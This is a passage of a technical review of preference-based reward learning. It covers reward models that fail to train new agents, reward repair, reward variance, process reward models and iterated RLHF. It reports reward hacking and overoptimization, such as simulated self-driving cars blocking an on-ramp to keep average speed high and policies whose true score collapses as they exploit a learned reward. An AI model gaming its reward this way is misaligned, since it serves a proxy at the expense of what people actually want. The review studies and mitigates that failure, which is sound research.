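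Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. A program generated preferences from the true reward, following the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers fitted each reward model to 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. They varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps, so it trained for between about 20,000 and 160,000 steps between rounds of labeling.

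Each setting had ten runs of reward learning, and each run's reward model was used to train five relearners, for a total of 50 per setting. The relearners used the same learning algorithm and settings as the samplers. This is close to the smallest possible change of policy, since only the starting parameters differ and the reward no longer changes during training.

With more training, the agents trained alongside the reward models performed better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward models performed worse. Ranking the reward models by the performance of the original agents would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

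McKinney and colleagues looked for the reason in the comparisons. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, nearly all the segments had high true reward, while a dataset from a 1-million-step run covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. They hypothesize that a sampler that improves quickly leaves few comparisons of bad or middling behavior, so the reward model overfits to good behavior and gives poor guidance to an agent that starts out unable to run.

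For example, suppose that the true reward is the robot's speed, from 0 to 10, and that the data compares only speeds of 8 or more. Both learned rewards in the table fit these comparisons perfectly, because each rises by one point for each unit of speed above 8.

| Speed | True reward | Learned reward A | Learned reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.004 |
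| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 2.008 |

A sampler already running at speed 8 will speed up to 10 under either reward. Reward A wrongly gives 6 for standing still and only 4 for running at full speed, so it gives a relearner that starts from a standstill no incentive to move. Reward B ranks every speed correctly, but going from 0 to 8 adds only 0.008, which the randomness of training could easily hide.

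The coverage hypothesis is compatible with either kind of failure. McKinney and colleagues report the relearners' true reward in HalfCheetah, but that doesn't show which kind occurred. They also did not test the hypothesis directly. One such test could add comparisons of poor behavior to the data from an 8-million-step run and check whether relearners recover.

### Two gridworlds

A second experiment uses the "stay inside" environment, a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. For relearning, McKinney and colleagues calculated the near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training an agent step by step, so slow or unlucky training can't explain a bad result.

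With a single reward network, the relearners' results varied widely over 20 runs. Some did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. The samplers had mostly stayed in the inner half, so the data included little from the outer half, and the networks sometimes gave cells there high scores that the data didn't support. If such a score exceeded every score in the inner half, the new policy went to that cell.

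The researchers then used the average of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. All the relearners did at least as well as their samplers. If five networks make independent errors of equal size, averaging cuts the typical error by about 55%, so a falsely high reward is less likely to exceed the real ones. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so a developer looking only at samplers would have seen no reason to prefer the ensemble.

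The HalfCheetah effect did not appear in a simpler 10-by-10 grid where the agent only had to reach one corner. Relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and training the samplers for longer did not significantly harm the relearners. After about 400,000 steps, the learned reward began to move away from the true one as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. A learned reward can evidently become less accurate by a general measure and still work as well for relearning.

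McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward, in which case the relearner matches it, or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether. Another possible reason is that when the policy is calculated directly, the reward doesn't have to guide a learner from bad behavior to good, so a reward like B in the table would cause no trouble. If weak guidance contributed to the problem in HalfCheetah, this grid could not have reproduced it.

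### A reward or a policy?

McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method does not really learn a reward function if its rewards can't be used to train new agents. They argue that it is at most a way to learn a policy from preferences, with the reward function as a useful aid during training. They accept that this is enough for someone who needs one policy for one environment and can then discard the reward, but it isn't enough for someone who later wants to train a more capable agent on the same reward.

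A reward model that works only for its sampler resembles a decision-focused predictor, but not every learned reward is like this. In the researchers' experiments, new policies did as well as the old ones with five networks in one grid and with a single network in the other. The researchers caution that their environments are simple and that what helps there may not help at a larger scale.

A reward that fails to train a new agent may still describe what people want. Leike and colleagues point out that even a correct reward can leave an agent badly trained, because the reward is too sparse, the training settings are poor or the agent explores too little. They call this the reward-result gap, and suggest that developers may have to adapt a reward to a particular agent's shortcomings. The gap doesn't explain the stay-inside failures, because there the calculated policy followed the learned reward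 almost perfectly.

### Repaired rewards that trained new policies

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) report a more favorable test, designed in response to McKinney and colleagues. They start with a hand-written reward $r_{\text{proxy}}$ and learn a correction $g$ from preferences, so the final reward is $r_{\text{proxy}}+g$.

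In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect comparisons between its behavior and that of a fixed reference policy. They then fit the correction by minimizing

$$L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}}+g)\;+\;\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]\;+\;\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_w)^2\big].$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalizes any correction to pairs of trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that the handwritten reward already ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the third term penalizes corrections to the preferred trajectory $\tau_w$. Suppose the handwritten reward gives 5 to the worse of two trajectories and 3 to the better one. Raising the better trajectory's reward could fix the order but would be penalized, while lowering the worse one's could fix it without a penalty. The method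 therefore tends to remove undeserved reward and leave other rewards unchanged.

The researchers tried retraining in simulations of highway traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic policy. In each, optimizing the handwritten reward leads to bad behavior. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars keep the average speed high by blocking an on-ramp. Newly initialized policies trained on the repaired rewards reached near-optimal true reward in all three simulations.

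Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies for longer than they had during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the policies stayed as good or improved. In the insulin simulation, true reward eventually fell after substantially longer training. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. The reward worked for new initial policies, but this advice still ties it to an amount of optimization.

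These results show that a reward shaped by preferences can be reusable, but they don't show why. The tests used three random seeds and simulated labels, and the researchers did not run the same retraining test on rewards learned from scratch. The handwritten reward may help by giving sensible values to behavior that the comparisons don't cover. In a separate gridworld test, the method did not reach near-optimal performance when the researchers replaced the handwritten reward with a random network.

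When the researchers used a randomly initialized policy as the reference, the repair worked about as well as before. They conclude that the reference needs to cover enough different behavior but doesn't need to perform well. This fits the coverage hypothesis, since the 8-million-step HalfCheetah data lacked comparisons between a trained policy and a random one. The support is indirect because the test measured the policies trained during the repair, not new ones.

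The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. Under strong assumptions, including noiseless labels and exhaustive comparisons, the optimal policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy once further repair no longer changes the reward. The guarantee covers a new policy trained on this reward only if training reaches that same optimal policy. If training stops short, the new policy may behave in ways that were never compared with anything.

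### Correct scores with too weak a signal

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the second kind of failure in language models. The quantity that matters in their theory is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the responses that a policy actually writes:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

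Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, whereas variance depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy produces each response. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, so Razin and colleagues put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

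Their first theorem shows that in policy-gradient training, which includes PPO, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance, averaged over the training prompts, raised to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. When all the likely responses score almost the same, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly as training continues. The minimum time applies to raising the true reward as well as the learned score.

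Theorem 3 shows that there are two reward models and two groups of starting policies such that each reward model trains a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. The proof uses two good responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. One reward model gives a high score to $y_1$ and the same low score to every other response, and the other does this for $y_2$.

For example, suppose policy P writes $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_2$ one time in a million, and policy Q does the reverse. If the first reward model gives $y_1$ a score of 1 and all other responses 0, the reward variance is 0.09 for P and about 0.000001 for Q. In the simplified setting of the theorem, without a KL penalty, the time until $y_1$ becomes common is roughly one over its starting probability, or about 10 units for P and a million for Q. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally good, the two policies are equally good at the start, so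 Q's slower progress isn't due to lower ability.

Given enough time, Q would also learn to write $y_1$, and its true reward would be high. In that sense, the failure comes from the training signal. But the example doesn't fully separate the training signal from accuracy, because the first reward model also underrates $y_2$, a good response that Q often writes.

Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting policy, some reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, yet training on it raises true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on another that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises it much faster. The slow model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, whereas the fast one scores a single good response far above the rest. Theorems 2 and 3 both assume that every response has its own adjustable probability and that training uses exact gradients,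 neither of which is true of real language models.

Razin and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained five smaller reward models on labels from a gold reward model, using data that ranged from comparisons of the starting policy's own responses to comparisons of responses in the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the gold model's rewards without changing their order. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model.

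| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, reduced differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with reduced reward differences raised true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. These negative correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general, because there were only six models and one was built to be accurate but have small reward differences.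 An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

For the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. But with longer training, true reward under the learned models leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Low reward variance slows training, whereas wrong scores limit what further training can achieve.

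Of the five reward models in the table, the one fitted entirely to UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's own responses, and it had the lowest variance. Reward models of this kind trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. A reward model reused with a different policy can therefore have both low accuracy on that policy's responses and low variance.

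### Reward models and policies with different origins

Developers often download reward models that others have trained. Razin and colleagues tested four of these on several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, again using a gold reward model to measure true reward. The one that produced the highest true reward depended on the starting policy.

One of the four reward models had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in learned score. It was also the least accurate on RewardBench, a widely used test, scoring 65.4% compared with 90.9% for the best. Its high variance gave a strong training signal, but its scores were inaccurate, so the large gains in learned score did not carry over to true reward.

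A high leaderboard rank is therefore a poor reason to choose a reward model for a particular policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance in the trained policy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished and from real users. In most of the test, a reward model must give the highest score to the one correct response out of four. The responses come from 20 models or from people, so the test measures accuracy on a broad mixture rather than on any one policy's output. One part also uses requests with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, where a reward model does best if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread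 among the right ones.

Accuracy on the new test correlated strongly with the results of best-of-$n$ selection. It was a helpful but insufficient guide for PPO training, so picking the highest-scoring reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues concluded that developers should build the reward model from a model of the same lineage as the policy, since performance can otherwise degrade significantly.

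A weak signal could partly explain the difference between selection and training. Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it, however small the gaps between scores. PPO also needs the gaps to be large enough. Another possible explanation is that PPO changes the policy's responses during training, and a reward model of different lineage may start to misjudge them. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring both the reward variance and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses as training proceeds.

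A developer can build a reward model from the same base model as the policy but fit it to comparisons of other models' responses, so shared lineage does not imply shared data. The finding by Malik and colleagues suggests that the model the reward model was built from matters, as well as the policy that wrote the compared responses.

### Process reward models with other policies

Process reward models are a useful test of accuracy because developers often use them only to choose among a policy's solutions or partial solutions, without training the policy. Small gaps between scores do no harm in this setting, so a bad result means the reward model picked badly.

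Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested seven process reward models on competition mathematics. They call a process reward model on-policy if its training data came from the policy it is used with, and offline otherwise. Training a new reward model for every policy would be expensive, so they studied how well existing ones transfer to other policies. The table shows the results of using existing reward models to guide searches by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 500 problems.

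| Process reward model | Source of its training solutions | Model it was built from | Search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B | Poor |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Poor |
| RLHFlow-Deepseek | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Poor |
| Skywork (two sizes) | Llama 2, fine-tuned, and Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-Math | Improved with more computing |
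| Qwen2.5-Math (two sizes) | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-Math | Improved with more computing |

The poor results were sometimes worse than majority voting, which ignores the reward model and takes the most common final answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had not written the training solutions for any of the seven reward models, yet four of them worked well with it. A change of policy therefore does not by itself make a process reward model useless.

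Shared lineage did not help here either. The two RLHFlow models were built from the model they were guiding, and both did badly. This suggests that lineage can't make up for other weaknesses, but it doesn't contradict Malik and colleagues, whose warning is about training a policy with reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to poor generalization across policies, but their experiment can't measure this effect because it had no on-policy reward model for comparison. Differences in the reward models' general quality may also explain the results. Search performance rose with a reward model's measured ability to judge individual steps, and the Qwen2.5-Math models scored highest on that measure. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, the larger Skywork model and both Qwen2.5-Math models again worked well, while the others did poorly.

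The harm from using a reward model with a different policy depends partly on how a developer uses the scores. In beam search, the policy writes several versions of the next step, the reward model keeps the best few, and the policy continues from those. In best-of-$n$, the reward model chooses only among complete solutions. Liu and colleagues found that search usually did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math reward models, while best-of-$n$ usually did better with weaker ones. They explain that selecting every step with an unreliable reward model can leave the search with only bad partial solutions. If a reward model has a 90% chance of keeping a correct path at each step, independently of the other steps, it keeps that path through ten steps only about 35% of the time.

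One example suggests that a reward model's scores can reflect the habits of its source policy. The solutions used to train RLHFlow-Mistral averaged 237 tokens, or pieces of text, compared with 333 for RLHFlow-Deepseek. When Liu and colleagues used each reward model to guide the same policy, RLHFlow-Mistral gave high scores to short responses and led to wrong answers, while RLHFlow-Deepseek led to longer, correct answers. The two reward models have the same base model, so the difference probably comes from their training data, though this was only a case study.

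Transfer was weaker on harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. As Liu and colleagues sampled more solutions, the chance that at least one was correct rose a lot for both policies, but the gains from using the reward models remained moderate. The policies often wrote a correct solution that the reward model failed to select.

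## Does refreshing the model on the current policy's outputs restore it?

Refitting a reward model on the current policy's outputs usually makes its scores more reliable for that policy. But optimizing the policy against the new scores changes its outputs again, so developers have to repeat the refresh. In each round, they sample pairs of responses from the current policy, have people label them, refit the reward model and optimize the policy against it.

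Developers have used this loop for years. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic adopted it in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable among high-scoring responses, where they had little data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 2 report as warning that a fixed reward model becomes inaccurate as the policy changes. Llama 3 also went through several rounds of sampling and retraining.

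### When does the loop settle?

Other kinds of prediction also change the data they are later tested on. An election forecast, for example, can affect turnout and so the result. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such cases in 2020, called performative prediction. Write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$. Repeated retraining means

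$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged. For a reward model, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of comparisons that developers get by optimizing a policy against the model's scores, sampling from that policy and labeling the samples.

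*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the main theorem, which has three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$. Its gradient must change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. Changing the parameters by one unit must move the data distribution by at most $s$, called the sensitivity. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

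If $s<\gamma/L$, retraining converges to a single stable point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most $sL/\gamma$. If this ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If the ratio exceeds one, or the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can diverge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with no stable point.

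An optimizer that always picks the highest score breaks the sensitivity condition. Suppose two responses score 1.00 and 0.99. The policy always writes the first, but if refitting lowers that response's score by 0.02, the policy always writes the second. A tiny change in the reward model replaces all the data, so no finite $s$ is large enough.

A KL penalty limits how much a small change in reward scores can change the policy. If the two responses were equally likely at first, the optimized policy produces the first with probability $\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)/\beta\big)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The slope is at most $1/(4\beta)$, so at $\beta=0.1$ a change of 0.02 in the score gap moves the probability by at most 5 percentage points. Doubling $\beta$ halves this limit.

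Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO training generally violates the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. The Bradley–Terry loss also isn't strongly convex, since it becomes almost flat when score gaps are large and doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. For a neural network, it may not be convex in the parameters at all. The theorem therefore helps explain why a loop might settle or oscillate, but it doesn't guarantee that a loop used for language models will settle.

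The earlier example with answers of three lengths shows both outcomes. Only answers of length 2 have any true reward, and the reward model can only multiply the length by a number $\theta$. Suppose that in each round the developers have unlimited comparisons and restart training from the original policy, which averages a true reward of 0.450. The table gives the average true reward after each round.

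| Round | $\beta=0.1$, newest comparisons only | $\beta=0.1$, all comparisons so far | $\beta=1$, newest comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.495 |
| 2 | below 0.001 | 0.512 | 0.477 |
| 3 | below 0.001 | 0.474 | 0.486 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.510 | 0.482 |

With the weak penalty and only the newest comparisons, the policy alternates indefinitely between two bad lengths, 1 and 3, even though each reward model is the best fit to its newest data. The first reward model gives long answers higher rewards, so the policy mostly writes answers of length 3. Most of the informative new comparisons are then between lengths 2 and 3, where the shorter answer wins, and refitting changes $\theta$ from 0.35 to −0.88. The next policy almost always writes answers of length 1, and refitting on its comparisons raises $\theta$ to 1.

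At $\beta=0.1$, the loop has a fixed point with a true reward of 0.513, but a small departure from it grows nearly fivefold each round. At $\beta=1$, a small departure roughly halves each round. Keeping all the old comparisons also makes the loop settle, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and changes the fit less.

### Why a stable reward model need not be the best one

In the last column of the table, the rewards settle at 0.483, below both the 0.495 from the first round and the 0.515 that a different $\theta$ would have given. Retraining searches for the reward model that best predicts comparisons from the current policy, regardless of how good the next policy will be.

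*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves with a short example that the gap can be much larger. The data are a single value $z=s\theta$, and the loss is $-L\theta z+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by $sL/\gamma$, so $\theta$ converges to zero whenever that ratio is below one. But the loss a deployed model incurs is $(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}-sL)\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero if $sL/\gamma$ is above one half. When the ratio is between one half and one, retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest loss.

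With $L=\gamma=1$ and $s=0.75$, a modeler who starts at $\theta=1$ has a loss of −0.25. Retraining raises it to −0.14, then −0.08, and eventually to 0, the worst possible value. Each retrained model is the best one for the data it was fitted to but does worse in use than the model before it.

Miller and colleagues conclude that one has to anticipate how the data will respond instead of retraining until nothing changes. They propose estimating the response first, then optimizing with the estimate. The bilevel method of Chakraborty and colleagues does something similar for reward models, but it still optimizes the accuracy of predicted choices.

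Wolf and colleagues suggest that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimized, since retraining after optimization would return the same model. This holds only if the new comparisons could reveal the model's mistakes. Suppose a policy produces only response $a$, although people would prefer $b$. Every new comparison is between $a$ and itself, so any set of scores fits equally well, and the old model counts as stable even if it wrongly scores $a$ above $b$.

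### Four rounds with new labels

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop four times on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing methods of learning from feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model replaced human labelers.

In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They then optimized the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they measured the reward model's scores and the gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

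The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so moving 200 nats from the starting policy subtracted just 0.02 points from the reward. This made the experiment a hard test, because the policy could move very far. In the first round it did, and beyond about 200 nats its gold score collapsed and fell below zero.

Refreshing helped considerably. After four rounds, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence for all three ways of selecting comparisons. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed each round. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method tested.

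The average gap also hid some of the remaining disagreement. Wolf and colleagues put each reward model's scores on a common scale and compared their whole distribution with that of the gold scores. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, and they did so fastest in the first round.

The researchers tried training the reward model on the newest batch of comparisons alone, on all batches together, and on a sample from all batches that was no larger than one batch. Training on all batches worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling did slightly better than using the newest batch alone.

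Training on the comparisons from every round may help mostly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the full collection has four times as many comparisons as either of the two smaller datasets, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more comparisons reduce overoptimization. The two smaller datasets are the same size and differ little in their results, which suggests that mixing old and new comparisons matters less than having more of them.

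The results with the newest batch alone are better evidence that refreshing itself helps. The first and fourth reward models were each fitted to one batch of comparisons and used to train policies that started from the same supervised model. The main difference was which policy had written the responses, and the later reward model was much more robust. This configuration had only four seeds, but the results suggest that comparisons from an already optimized policy can be more useful than the same number from the original policy.

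This test resembles relearning because the last reward model had to guide a policy from the beginning again. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, reward models fitted mostly to good behavior failed to do this. A supervised language model starts out much more capable than a randomly initialized robot, which may be why the problem did not appear here.

The instability in the three-length example did not appear either, despite the weak penalty and even when the researchers discarded the old comparisons. PPO stops long before it reaches the policy with the highest score, and real reward models can represent much more than a preference for length. Both should make the data change less sharply than in the example. But four rounds are too few to show that the loop converges.

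### Restarting the policy and keeping variety

Developers also have to decide where each new round of optimization starts. Wolf and colleagues compared starting from the supervised policy, from the latest policy, and from a point partway between the last round's initial and final parameters.

Restarting from the initial policy was the safest option. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point partway between the initial and latest policies gave steady improvement, more so with the larger reward model, but did not restore the runs that had deteriorated most. A refreshed reward model may correctly score a damaged policy's outputs and still be unable to repair the policy.

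Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied. Such a policy usually also has low reward variance, which slows further training.

Less variety also makes new labels less useful. If a policy gives the same answer to a prompt 90% of the time, at least 81% of sampled pairs contain the same answer twice. Those pairs contain no information about preferences, and the rest may not include answers people would like better. Restarting the policy lets it find different behavior under the new scores but discards any useful behavior found in the last round.

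Old comparisons preserve some of the lost variety because they include responses that the current policy no longer writes. They can therefore stop the new reward model from giving those responses high scores again. Without them, the policy could return to an old mistake after each refit, much as it alternates between short and long answers in the example. However, keeping them means that each reward model takes longer to train as the number of rounds grows.

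Wolf and colleagues tried to avoid pooling the data from successive rounds by combining the reward models instead. With the smaller models, averaging either their scores or their parameters gave no clear gain over using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling all the data. This requires running several reward models during optimization, so the extra computation happens then instead.

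The gold model judged all four rounds by one fixed standard, which human labelers may fail to do when the outputs become unfamiliar.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to refresh the reward model without collecting new labels, which are expensive. They attribute overoptimization to a reward model too limited to fit all responses, so they refit it to the same comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is likely to produce.

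Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy and $\pi$ the current one. A comparison appears in the data when someone picks a prompt, the policy writes two responses, and a labeler prefers one. Changing the policy affects only the probability of the two responses. The probabilities of the prompt and of the labeler's choice are the same as before, so they cancel, and the density ratio for the whole comparison is

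$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying each term of the Bradley–Terry loss by $w$ gives the loss that comparisons from $\pi$ would have given:

$$L_\pi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\Big[-\,w(x,y_w,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In the example with three lengths, the policy at $\beta=0.1$ came to write mostly long answers. Reweighting would then count a comparison of lengths 2 and 3 about 1,000 times as much as one of lengths 1 and 2. With unlimited data, refitting with these weights gives $\theta=-0.88$, the same value new labels would give. Perfect reweighting therefore has the same strengths as fresh comparisons, but it also causes the same swings from one round to the next.

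With limited data, the method is less reliable. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds $W$ and no single comparison has a loss above $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta)-L_\pi(\theta_\pi)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)+W C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} .$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the reweighted fit, $\theta_\pi$ is the best possible fit for the current policy, and $N$ is the number of comparisons. The term $\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this type of reward model can fit random noise. For many standard model classes, it also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so doubling the largest weight requires about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

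Weights for text can become very large. If each of 50 words in a response becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 117 times as likely, and a pair of such responses has a weight of nearly 14,000. The researchers used 278,496 comparisons in their summarization experiments, so with $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term of the bound would be about 71. The bound would then guarantee nothing, since even a reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of only 0.69.

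The bound also concerns the accuracy of predicted choices. Ackermann and colleagues state that correcting the reward model does not ensure that training reaches the best policy.

They first tested the method on a problem simple enough to draw. Each action is a point in a square, and the true reward forms a pattern of bumps over it. The reward model was a neural network with only four hidden units, too few to represent all the bumps. The initial policy sampled points from a broad normal distribution centered in the square.

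The first reward model was accurate for the initial policy but became less accurate as the policy changed, and true reward rose and then began to fall. The researchers refitted the reward model to the original comparisons after every 200,000 samples, using the full weights. The policy became nearly optimal within three rounds, while standard PPO stagnated. This case favors reweighting because the initial policy covered much of the square and the main problem was the reward model's limited capacity.

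### How much did the weights contribute in language models?

In their main language experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. The table shows how often it scored a policy's summary higher than the dataset's reference summary.

| Starting model | Supervised policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Two rounds of the method | Three rounds |
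|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The figures for the smallest model are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points in the last three columns, while the others come from single runs. Gains on a set of chatbot instructions were smaller, about 3 or 4 points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the summaries, three rounds raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%, so the benefit does not depend on the original gold model.

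The method increased training time by only about 19%, because refitting a reward model takes far less time than generating new responses. In a longer run, the win rate was 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five, so the gains flattened here too.

These results support the whole procedure, which changes more than the reward model's weights. After each round, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original supervised one. The researchers also reset the part of PPO that estimates expected reward. They tested these two changes separately, in single runs with the smallest model.

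| Method | Win rate | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the moved KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference while keeping the first reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. The three-round result is 4.2 points above the moved-reference result, which is more suggestive but comes from only one run.

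The weights themselves were also almost uniform. Ackermann and colleagues limited their variance by mixing the two policies in the denominator and then raising the ratio to a small power:

$$w'=\left(\frac{P_\pi}{0.9\,P_\mu+0.1\,P_\pi}\right)^{0.001},$$

where $P_\mu$ and $P_\pi$ are the probabilities of the two responses under each policy. The fraction can't exceed 10, so no comparison can get a weight above 1.0023. A comparison that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. Very long or very unlikely responses can fall somewhat lower, but the old data mostly count as they did before.

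The researchers say the exponent roughly averages the density ratio over the words of a response. For two responses of 106 tokens each, a geometric mean would need an exponent of about 0.005, so their choice flattens the weights further. They also tried exponents up to 0.03 without the mixing, and win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no consistent trend, compared with 64.4% for standard PPO. If stronger reweighting were responsible for most of the gain, a thirtyfold increase in the exponent would probably have had a clearer effect.

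A short derivation suggests another explanation. With the penalty measured from the latest policy, ideal optimization gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0e^{r_1/\beta}$ in the first round and

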